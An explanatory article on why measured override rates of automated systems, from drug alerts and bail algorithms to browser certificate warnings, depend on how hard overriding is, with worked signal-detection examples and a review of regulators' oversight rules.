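# How the difficulty of overriding an automated system affects measured override rates

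## What is an override rate, and what do people conclude from it?

A person overrides an automated system by going against its recommendation or warning, or by stopping or changing what it proposes to do or is already doing. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of times a person could have overridden the system. The acceptance rate, which researchers who study browser warnings call adherence, is the share of those times that the person does what the system advises or proposes. Hospitals track how often doctors dismiss drug alerts, and auditors have checked how often police officers depart from a computed risk score. The override rate depends partly on how difficult it is to override the system, but people commonly treat it as a measure of disagreement with the system or of the system's quality.

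For example, a café's payment terminal proposes a 20% tip, which the customer can accept with one tap. To leave another amount, the customer has to open a second screen, type a figure and confirm it while the barista watches. Friction is the time, steps, effort, explanation, permission or personal risk that an action requires, apart from its merits. The relative friction of overriding is the friction of overriding minus the friction of accepting, which here is a few seconds and some embarrassment.

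Suppose that 30 of every 100 customers would choose another amount if both choices took one tap. That 30% is the underlying disagreement. If only 12 of them actually change the amount, the logged override rate is 12%. The other 18 still disagree with the suggested tip. Perhaps they wanted to leave 18%, and the difference was too small to bother with a second screen, whereas a customer whose order never arrived will go to that screen and enter zero. A person's override threshold is how strong the evidence against the system must be before they override it. If the owner moved the blank field to the first screen, the threshold would fall and the override rate would rise, even though nobody's opinion about tipping had changed.

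Rules, as well as screen design, can make a system harder to override. For example, officials who use one UK Home Office tool must give a written reason for rejecting its recommendation but not for accepting it.

### Four settings

Some systems recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. The offices' advisers had the authority to reject the program's recommendation by moving someone to another category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

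Other systems warn people about something they are about to do. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, the screen shows a warning that it interacts with another drug, and she clicks past the message. A soft stop is an alert that interrupts users but lets them dismiss it on their own. A hard stop blocks the action or allows it only with a third party's permission.

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, may ask before it runs a command, and the programmer can veto it. Finally, a person may have to take control of a system that is already running, such as by braking a car that steers itself, and the system often doesn't prompt them to do so. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

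| Setting | What an override amounts to | What usually happens if the person takes the easiest course |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | Leaving the course on offer and choosing another | The recommendation becomes the decision |
| Dismissing a warning | Carrying on with one's own plan | With a soft stop, the plan goes ahead despite the warning |
| Vetoing a proposed action | Stopping the system before it acts | The action goes ahead after one click |
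| Taking control | Interrupting the system while it acts | The system keeps running |

A high override rate therefore means opposite things in different rows of the table. A doctor can dismiss an alert and carry on as she intended, but to heed it she has to cancel the order, find another drug and perhaps ring the pharmacy. Overriding this kind of alert can take less effort than heeding it, which pushes the override rate up. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to depart from the offered course and answer for the alternative, which pushes the rate down. Doctors who dismiss 90% of their alerts may have stopped reading them, whereas caseworkers who reject 90% of their recommendations are doing extra work each time because they cannot accept what the system produces.

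Published override rates are easy to misread. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of medication alerts that reported override rates from 46% to 96%. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the program's recommendation in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. These figures don't establish that Spanish police trust their software more than doctors trust theirs.

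### What counts, and out of how many

Even within one setting, the override rate depends on what is counted, so a vendor and a critic could cite different correct figures to support opposite conclusions. For example, five doctors on a hospital ward might write 20 prescriptions that each set off at least one alert, for 50 alerts in total. One busy doctor writes 12 of the prescriptions and dismisses all 30 of the resulting alerts. The other four doctors write two prescriptions each and get five alerts each. They heed one alert per prescription and dismiss the rest. The override rate per alert is 84% (42 of 50). The rate per prescription is 60% (12 of 20), if an override means that the doctor dismissed every alert. The average of the five doctors' personal rates is 68%, and the share of doctors who overrode at least once is 100%.

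Modified recommendations cause a similar difficulty. Singh and colleagues distinguish between accepting a clinical recommendation, modifying it (for example, prescribing the same drug at a lower dose) and rejecting it. If clinicians accept 70 recommendations in 100, modify 20 and reject 10, the override rate is 10% or 30%, depending on whether modifications count as overrides. Singh and colleagues consider a modification partly favourable to the system, because the clinician's choice is close to the recommended one. Counting it as an override loses that information.

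Some interventions are not logged as overrides. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues say an overseer can intervene by overwriting a decision, changing the system's inputs or delegating the intervention to someone else. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has merely misplaced a comma. If an official corrects the comma, runs the case again and accepts the new, sensible result, the log may show an acceptance even though the official caught an error.

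Override rates also leave out abandoned attempts. Suppose a reviewer clicks "reject", sees a form with six required fields, goes back and clicks "accept". Unless the software stores the first click, the record looks the same as if the reviewer had agreed from the start.

The denominator can also include cases that no human ever saw. If officials check one decision in ten and overturn 10% of those they check, the override rate is 10% of reviewed decisions but 1% of all decisions. For a self-driving car, opportunities to override are hard to define because the driver could take over at any second, so analysts divide by miles or hours driven instead.

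### Regulators

European data protection law gives regulators a reason to care about the override rate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can take a decision out of the article's reach by involving a person, but only if that involvement is more than token. An override rate of zero suggests that it is not.

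The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wanted organisations' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The law might class such reviewers' decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone was only a reason to ask what the reviewers had done. The ICO also wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and to feel confident that no one would penalise them for doing so.

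The Dutch Data Protection Authority came closer to using the rate as a metric. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, its March 2025 consultation recommended that organisations track how often assessors reject or modify an algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for evaluation. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines at the end of July that year. The consultation text also addresses friction by prompting organisations to ask how assessors can go against the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, complement or correct its data. It also describes a less visible obstacle, using the example of a recruiter who leaves an interview with the impression that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, while the algorithm has rated the candidate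 a 9 based on a cover letter. With only an impression to set against a precise score, the recruiter may begin to doubt that impression and become reluctant to override the algorithm, however easy the interface makes it.

By 2026 the ICO had described the reviewer's role more fully in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The ICO expects the reviewer to check the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The guidance sets no minimum override rate.

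A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests why a single threshold would be a poor test. A tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks properly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager studies 20 green candidates and rejects eight, then glances at 80 red ones and rescues none. The override rate is 40% for green candidates and zero for red ones, but the pooled rate is 8%, which looks like modest but real scrutiny.

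The EU's AI Act deals with oversight mainly through design. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when available evidence shows it is wrong. These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of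 systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it does not set an override rate or specify how easy overriding must be.

### Product teams

In *Measuring What Matters*, a proposal for evaluating AI search on property websites, Nkoom (2026) warns against treating a high acceptance rate as evidence of quality. Companies that sell AI recommendations may be tempted to do so because they have a commercial interest in the number. Nkoom defines the acceptance rate as the proportion of recommendations that users save, share or tour exactly as offered, and includes it among six basic metrics for the stated purpose of detecting overreliance. If buyers accept most suggestions but the tours seldom lead to offers, Nkoom takes this as a sign that people are following the system uncritically. On this view, a healthy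 product shows "meaningful overrides", particularly among experienced buyers.

Nkoom does not specify how many overrides would be meaningful. Nkoom also calls the override rate the complement of the acceptance rate, and counts an override when a user adjusts filters, asks for different criteria or dismisses a listing. These definitions leave out a buyer who scrolls past a house, which neither accepts nor overrides the recommendation and must be the most common response on a property website. Nkoom further proposes that high acceptance together with little use of the system's explanations is the most reliable signal of misplaced trust. It could be, but the same pattern would appear if the recommendations were good and users had to tap again to see the explanations.

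### Overrides as training data

In medicine, by contrast, people usually take a high override rate as evidence against the alerts. Doctors who see too many alerts, especially false ones, develop alert fatigue and respond more weakly or slowly. Singh and colleagues object that this interpretation treats every override as waste. They propose training clinical AI on overrides, much as developers tune chatbots on people's choices between two answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has expressed a preference between two actions. She is also an expert, and the patient's later health gives some indication of whether she was right.

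The obstacle is that clinicians override for many reasons, only some of which concern the recommendation. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five categories:

- Context: the clinician knows something that the system does not, for instance that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.
- Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees in principle but lacks the time, staff or tools, and puts the matter off until next week.
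- Protocol: a rule of the institution takes precedence.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry the recommendation out.

Workflow overrides come from the friction of accepting advice. Singh and colleagues give them zero weight in training because they carry no information about whether the advice was sound. Judgement overrides get full weight.

Capability gets a more elaborate treatment. The example is a drug for heart failure that the guidelines recommend. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician accepts it, as she accepts 95% of everything. A naive count gives two votes for the drug and one against, though only the experienced doctor weighed it up. Singh and colleagues therefore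 make the reliability of a choice depend on the clinician:

P(clinician prefers a to r) = σ( β(κ) × [R(a) − R(r)] ), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here r is the recommended action and a the alternative. R is the true value of an action for that patient under that payment contract, κ is the clinician's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the recommended action is worth one unit more than the alternative, a clinician with β = 3 will override the recommendation about 5% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 about 38% of the time. An override by the first clinician is stronger evidence, and the training procedure gives it more weight.

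This is a sensible way to represent noise, but it has no term for friction. The probability of overriding a better recommendation stays below one half however low β goes, because a clinician who chooses at random still accepts half the time. Yet in Singh and colleagues' illustration, early-career nurse practitioners override the heart-failure drug 80% of the time, against 15% for experienced doctors, and the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. Even if the nurse practitioners overrode every wrong recommendation, the equation would keep their rate under 58%. To reach 80%, it would need a separate term for the risk, unfamiliar procedure and extra monitoring that the clinician takes on by accepting. The figures are illustrative, and validation of the framework is still under way.

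Overrides are also hard to sort into the five categories. Clinicians do not label their reasons, so software has to infer the category from patterns, such as whether capable colleagues accept the same advice. Asking for reasons would help, but Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of form-filling is intolerable when dozens of recommendations arrive every hour. The categories also cover only overrides, so they miss cases where a clinician disagrees with a recommendation but accepts it because overriding it takes too many clicks.

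### Two readings of a low rate

People who see a low override rate usually conclude either that the system is good or that the reviewers are rubber-stamping its output. The 95% agreement between Spanish police and VioGén is consistent with both conclusions. The EDPS says such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers exercise their own judgement.

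Neither conclusion follows from the override rate alone, because different situations can produce the same rate. The override rate is the rate of disagreement multiplied by the share of disagreements that people act on, plus any overrides that occur without disagreement, such as those due to workflow. A rate of 5% can come from an office where staff disagree with 5% of the outputs and always override them, or from one where they disagree with 25% and override one in five of those. Staff in the second office read the files and form a view, so they are not rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense, but when they disagree they usually find that overriding is not worth the trouble or the danger.

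The Polish employment offices resembled the second office at least in their working conditions. The EDPS reports heavy workloads, insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines on when and how to override. In some places local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS cites the case to dispute the assumption that operators have adequate means to override. It also rejects the assumption that they have real authority to do so, since an operator may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Under such conditions one would expect a low override rate whether the program sorted people well or badly.

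How often reviewers disagree with a system also doesn't show how often it is wrong, because they may share its mistakes or lack the information to notice them. Singh and colleagues describe how a failure could produce a low override rate. If the clinicians in an organisation have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists, they override the referral recommendations, and the system learns to stop showing them. The override rate then falls because there are no referral recommendations left to override, and the patients who needed a cardiologist go unnoticed.

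A higher override rate would not show that people override appropriately, because they also override for bad reasons or fail to distinguish good advice from bad. An override is appropriate if independent review or the outcome shows that it was right. The EDPS cites an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received advice from an AI system designed to limit bias and others from one without that protection. The investigators found no tendency to follow the fair advice more than the unfair advice, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

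Airports test screeners' attention more directly. Software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they caught them. These are seeded errors, which are cases known to be wrong and placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. A supervisor who knows that a screener found 18 of 20 can estimate how often that screener catches threats, which can't be determined from the number of bags stopped that day.

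## How does the cost of overriding change what people do?

Friction takes several forms, and people do not always pay for it at the same moment.

| Kind of friction | Example | When the person pays |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | A browser asks for a second click before it opens a site it has warned about | At every override |
| Waiting | The button for going ahead stays grey for ten seconds | At every override |
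| Written reasons | A form asks why the recommendation was wrong | At every override |
| Sign-off | A supervisor has to approve, and may be busy or refuse | At every attempt, even if it fails |
| Lost work | A programmer who stops an AI agent halfway has to finish or undo the job by hand | At every override, and more if the agent has done a lot |
| Career risk | A judge releases a defendant whom the software rated dangerous | Only if the override turns out badly |

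Friction lowers the override rate in two main ways. People may want stronger evidence that the system is wrong before they override it, so their override threshold rises. They may also try to override the system but fail to finish because, for example, the supervisor is on leave or the page times out. This is attrition, which in its pure form does not depend on the merits of the case.

### An illustration with 1,000 recommendations

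The numbers in this example are invented. A council uses software that recommends whether to uphold or cancel parking fines on appeal. A reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. An override corrects an error if the recommendation was wrong and creates one otherwise.

The reviewer reads each file and forms an impression, x, of how strong the evidence against the recommendation is. x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for wrong recommendations and −1 for right ones. The two curves overlap because a right recommendation with a missing photograph can look worse than a wrong one with tidy paperwork.

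Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, describes the reviewer with two quantities. Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which here is 2 standard deviations. Her threshold, or criterion, is the value of x above which she overrides, and it depends on what she stands to gain or lose. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* explains that when a monkey can earn a larger reward for one answer, it shifts its threshold and gives that answer more often. Friction works like a smaller reward for overriding, so it raises the reviewer's threshold.

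At any given x, the curve for wrong recommendations is e²ˣ times as high as the curve for right ones. Right recommendations are nine times as common, so the odds that this recommendation is wrong are

odds = (100 / 900) × e²ˣ = e²ˣ / 9

A reviewer who wants to minimise errors overrides when the odds that a recommendation is wrong exceed 1, which happens when x is above ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. This threshold is 0.10 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for wrong recommendations, so 46% of them exceed it, and 2.10 above the centre for right ones, so 1.8% of those exceed it. She therefore corrects 46 errors and introduces 16 new ones. Her override rate is 6.2%, and 74% of her overrides are right. Including the 54 errors she misses, 70 errors remain, compared with 100 if nobody had checked.

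### When people want stronger evidence

Now suppose the council asks for a written justification of every override. Let L be how much the reviewer minds an error, k how much she minds the form, and p the probability that the recommendation is wrong. If she accepts, her expected loss is pL. If she overrides, it is (1 − p)L + k. She overrides when

p > ½ (1 + k / L)

Without the form, she needs to be more than 50% sure the system is wrong before she overrides it. If she minds the form about three-quarters as much as an error (k/L = 0.76), she needs to be 88% sure, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. This raises her threshold from 1.10 to 2.10.

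She now overrides 1.4% of the recommendations, correcting 14 errors and introducing one. Final errors have risen from 70 to 87, because about two-thirds of the overrides that disappeared would have corrected an error. A manager who audits only the overrides would miss this rise and conclude that the form has made her more accurate, since 94% of her overrides are now right, up from 74%.

L measures only how much the reviewer personally minds an error. If a wrongly upheld fine doesn't affect her and no one traces it back to her, a short form may be enough to raise k to three-quarters of L. Once k reaches L, she never overrides, however sure she is that the system is wrong.

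Laboratory experiments have found a similar shift when the cost is physical effort. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act* (Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen, 2017), ten people watched moving dots and reported the direction by pushing a robotic handle with the left or right hand. The experimenters increased the resistance of the left handle to 1.8 times that of the right, so gradually that most participants did not notice. Eight of the ten became less inclined to report leftward motion. *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions* found a similar bias, which hurt participants' performance, and *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* extended the finding to judgements about static patterns.

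In a later experiment by Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen, participants used the handles and also said yes or no aloud when asked whether the dots were moving in a named direction. After feeling the resistance, they wanted more evidence before saying yes to leftward motion, even though speaking took the same effort for either direction. Their sensitivity did not measurably change. Friction may therefore change what people conclude as well as what they are willing to report. If the same happens in offices, a reviewer who has spent months with an awkward reject button might come to see fewer errors, and asking for her opinion separately would not fully recover the judgement she would have made without the friction. However, this extrapolates a long way from small biases in judging dots.

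In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) studied something closer to an override, since participants could reverse a movement they had already begun. Even when reversing was easiest, people did so in only 1–5% of trials, and these changes of mind generally improved accuracy. When the experimenters moved the two targets further apart, three of the four participants changed their minds less often, by up to 90%. A force that resisted the reversal made no significant difference, perhaps because it was too weak.

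Burk and colleagues could not establish whether their participants wanted more evidence or stopped considering it sooner. The difference matters for oversight, because a reviewer who expects not to override has little reason to read the file closely. If careless reading cut the parking reviewer's sensitivity from 2 to 1, her best strategy, even without a form, would be to override fewer than 1% of the recommendations, which would leave about 99 errors uncorrected.

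A badly designed interface can also reduce sensitivity by stopping people from noticing the relevant cues, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Adding work does not necessarily help people notice more. In the experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to make an independent assessment took longer but were no better at overseeing the AI.

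### Career risk

A form takes as long to fill in for a good override as for a bad one, whereas blame mostly follows overrides that turn out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who must release or jail a defendant. Let c₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or misses court. A judge who weighs only these costs releases the defendant if the probability of misconduct is at most

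c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the software recommends jail, the judge may expect an additional personal loss, Δ, from releasing someone who then offends. The highest risk at which the judge will release anyone falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If all three costs are equal, the limit drops from one-half to one-third. A judge who considers a defendant 40% likely to offend now jails them, but would have released them without the threat of blame.

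McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with a larger Δ, the judge follows the recommendation at least as often. They also prove that decisions get no better and often get worse, because the judge stops using information that only the judge has. For example, the software's data may not include a defendant's answers in court. In some settings the judge would decide better with no recommendation. As a partial remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software withhold its recommendation when its prediction is least certain.

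In the parking example, the reviewer's threshold would rise by the same amount as before if she minded a wrong override 7.4 times as much as a wrong acceptance. Unlike having to fill in a form, the risk of blame would never stop a reviewer who was completely certain that the system was wrong, because she would not expect to be blamed.

Bail decisions in Kentucky suggest that such risks can matter even when the procedure for overriding is trivial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a June 2011 law that recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges decided by phone within minutes and could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Judges already had access to the same risk levels before the law, and Albright estimates that they used them in about 80% of cases,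 so the recommendations should have changed little if they only conveyed information about risk.

Albright estimates that the recommendations themselves increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright's explanation is that they protected judges from blame, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant offended. This makes accepting a recommendation less risky for the judge, and so makes overriding relatively harder without adding a step. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if judges simply found it easier to go along with a suggestion.

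Elections offer more direct evidence that career risk matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before competitive partisan elections, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote. Following more of these recommendations had little effect on how many defendants missed court or committed new offences.

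### When people give up

Suppose instead that a supervisor in the parking office must approve each override, and that half the requests lapse because nobody answers them. The reviewer's threshold is still 1.10. She completes 31 overrides, which correct 23 errors and introduce eight new ones. Her override rate is 3.1%, and 85 errors remain. The share of her overrides that are right is 74%, the same as before, so an audit of completed overrides would not reveal a problem.

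Attrition can also mislead researchers who try to measure sensitivity and threshold separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In the parking example, H is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, F is the share of right ones she overrides, and Z converts a share into standard deviations. Without friction, H is 0.46 and F is 0.018, which correctly gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1.10. When half her override requests lapse, H and F both halve, and the formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.6 and a threshold of 1.55, so she appears worse at spotting errors even though she spots just as many as before.

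People probably seldom abandon overrides this indiscriminately. A reviewer with a photograph that proves the software wrong will ring the supervisor again, whereas one with a vague suspicion may give up. Advance knowledge also matters, because someone who has filled in the form before can take it into account while reading the file, but a newcomer discovers it only after clicking "reject".

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the experimenters had planted them. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The group with the extra work made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues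 compare this to surveys, where people learn to give whichever answer spares them a follow-up question.

The extra work had little net effect on accuracy. The group with the extra work was right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent. A raised threshold and attrition would each reduce both good and bad corrections, so the experiment does not separate them. Looking for the right figure may also have shown some participants that the supposed AI had been correct. Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations wanting to avoid discouraging corrections have one group of people judge the figures and another correct those that the first group flags.

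### When friction helps

Making overrides harder can improve decisions if people override too readily. Suppose a second parking reviewer distrusts the software and judges every file as though half of all recommendations were wrong. He overrides whenever x is above 0. He corrects 84 of the 100 errors but also overrides 143 correct recommendations, leaving 159 errors, compared with 100 if there were no reviewer. If the justification form deters him as much as it does his colleague, his threshold rises from 0 to 1. His override rate then falls from 22.7% to 7.0%, and his final errors fall to about 70.

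| Reviewer | Friction | Override rate | Errors caught | Right cases spoiled | Final errors | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 6.2% | 46 | 16 | 70 | 74% |
| Careful | Threshold rises by 1 | 1.4% | 14 | 1 | 87 | 94% |
| Careful | Half of overrides lapse | 3.1% | 23 | 8 | 85 | 74% |
| Over-eager | None | 22.7% | 84 | 143 | 159 | 37% |
| Over-eager | Threshold rises by 1 | 7.0% | 50 | 20 | 70 | 71% |
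| Over-eager | Half of overrides lapse | 11.3% | 42 | 71 | 129 | 37% |

The same fall in the override rate can therefore accompany better or worse decisions. When both reviewers make half as many overrides, the careful reviewer leaves 15 more errors and the over-eager one leaves 29 fewer. Losing overrides at random reduces errors only if fewer than half of them were right.

A larger share of correct overrides doesn't prove that decisions have improved. A higher threshold raises that share for both reviewers, but total errors rise for one and fall for the other. To find out whether total errors had risen or fallen, the council would have to check some of the recommendations that the reviewers accepted. It could also vary how hard overriding is and see how many more overrides occur when it is easier, but that would show only how many overrides the difficulty had been discouraging.

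Real reviewers can also be too eager to override. In another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose which recommendations to override no better than at random. McLaughlin and Spiess are more pessimistic about friction partly because they assume that the judge interprets the evidence correctly. For the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, some friction could make decisions more accurate, although it would also hinder the minority whose overrides are good.

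### Defaults and the cost of accepting

The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing, even when changing it would be easy. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing with an AI whose suggestions appeared automatically in the text editor. One participant said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Some did not feel they had a choice to make, and writers readily kept text they only loosely agreed with. A log would record the kept suggestions as acceptances, although the writer may never have considered an override.

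A recommendation can also shift people's thresholds. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were misleading. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and the rest had no AI. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those without AI. People who had only the exploration tools did not differ significantly from those without AI. Sensitivity and overall accuracy were similar in every group, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

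A designer can also make overriding relatively easier by making acceptance harder. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a formula for this in a mathematical model of a person and a machine sharing control. In the simplest case, taking over is worthwhile only if the person's inclination to intervene, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds h / (h + a), where h is the person's cost of switching and a is the machine's. This threshold is 0.5 if the costs are equal and 0.75 if the person's cost is three times the machine's, and it stays the same if both costs double.

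*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which people taking a quiz had to click an extra button before consulting a language model. The button also reminded them how their own expertise compared with the model's. They consulted the model less, and their accuracy barely changed. Their behaviour also changed on topics that didn't have the extra button. An organisation that adds friction to one type of case and uses the same staff's other cases for comparison may therefore misjudge the effect of the friction.

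### Workarounds

Some people who find overriding too difficult get the result they want another way. The parking reviewer could change the arrival time and rerun the case until the software recommends cancelling the fine. She could also accept the recommendation to uphold the fine and then waive the payment on grounds of hardship. In both cases the log shows an acceptance. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reviews research reporting that hard stops in hospitals disrupt clinical work and often lead to unsafe workarounds.

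Suppose the parking reviewer uses a workaround for half of the 31 overrides that lapsed. The logged rate is still 3.1%, but she has departed from the software's recommendation in 4.7% of cases, and there are 78 final errors instead of 85. Her decisions are better than a reader would infer from the log, but anyone who uses the log to improve the software will treat the recommendations she evaded as ones she agreed with.

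### Simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* is a simulation of psychologists who review an AI's assessments of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Cenacchi and colleagues started from 276 recorded clinical interviews and generated 10,000 simulated cases for each of 48 combinations of interface, time pressure and reviewing style. They report that adding one confirmation click to overrides raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points, and describe the click as a guardrail that improves safety.

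A program simulated the psychologists' decisions. For each case, it assigns a probability to confirming the AI's assessment and to overriding it upwards or downwards, then draws one of these actions at random. If it draws an override whose probability is below a number called the friction parameter, it changes the override to a confirmation. For example, with the parameter at 0.3, a type of override that would otherwise happen in 25% of similar cases never happens. Friction in this program can only turn overrides into confirmations, so the direction of the result was certain before the simulation ran. The size of the result depends on the probabilities and the friction parameter that Cenacchi and colleagues chose.

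The rule removes the overrides that a simulated psychologist was unlikely to make, whether or not the AI was wrong about the patient, so it also differs from a person who wants stronger evidence before overriding. The 22.9-point increase includes both correct and incorrect acceptances, so it doesn't show that the click made decisions safer. Cenacchi and colleagues also argue that the click takes almost no time, because 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, but that is the speed of a program, and no psychologist could read a case so quickly.

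The simulation is more useful for testing software and for working out the consequences of a given assumption about friction. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians are far more complicated, and recommend labelling such results as simulated. They propose running small pilots with clinicians next and adjusting the program's parameters to match the overrides those clinicians make.

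## Do extra steps stop people from dismissing browser warnings?

Before a browser opens a site over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, it checks that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. The site's server sends a certificate, a file that names the site and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site, is in date, and has signatures that lead back to an authority the user's device trusts. If any check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning, which researchers often call an SSL warning after an older name for the encryption.

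A user who sees a browser warning can override it by clicking through to the site or adhere to it by turning back. Suppose someone tries to check her bank balance on an airport's wifi and sees a warning. If an attacker has intercepted the connection and she clicks through, the attacker can read and alter whatever passes between her and the bank. If the warning is a false alarm and she turns back, she doesn't get to check her balance even though the connection was safe.

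False alarms were very common. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered over a year. On Windows, wrong clocks on users' computers caused a third of the reports. A laptop whose clock is a month behind will treat a new certificate as not yet valid. On Android, 36% were caused by servers that left out a certificate needed to complete the chain of signatures. Hotel login pages, school filters and antivirus programs also set off warnings. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own mistakes produced the most reports.

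Acer and colleagues could assign a cause to about two-thirds of the reports. They did not try to estimate how many warnings were caused by real attacks, partly because an attacker who controls the network can block the report.

### One click or three

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Chrome and Firefox usage reports to see how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings. People clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings in Chrome, where this took one click, and 33.0% in Firefox, where it took three. The two extra clicks seem to have halved the override rate.

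However, the browsers also differed in which warnings people could bypass. Chrome did not let anyone bypass SSL warnings on certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, and the study counted only bypassable warnings. Firefox had few such blocks, so its figure included more warnings on sites where people are presumably careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The Firefox figure also comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people using pre-release versions.

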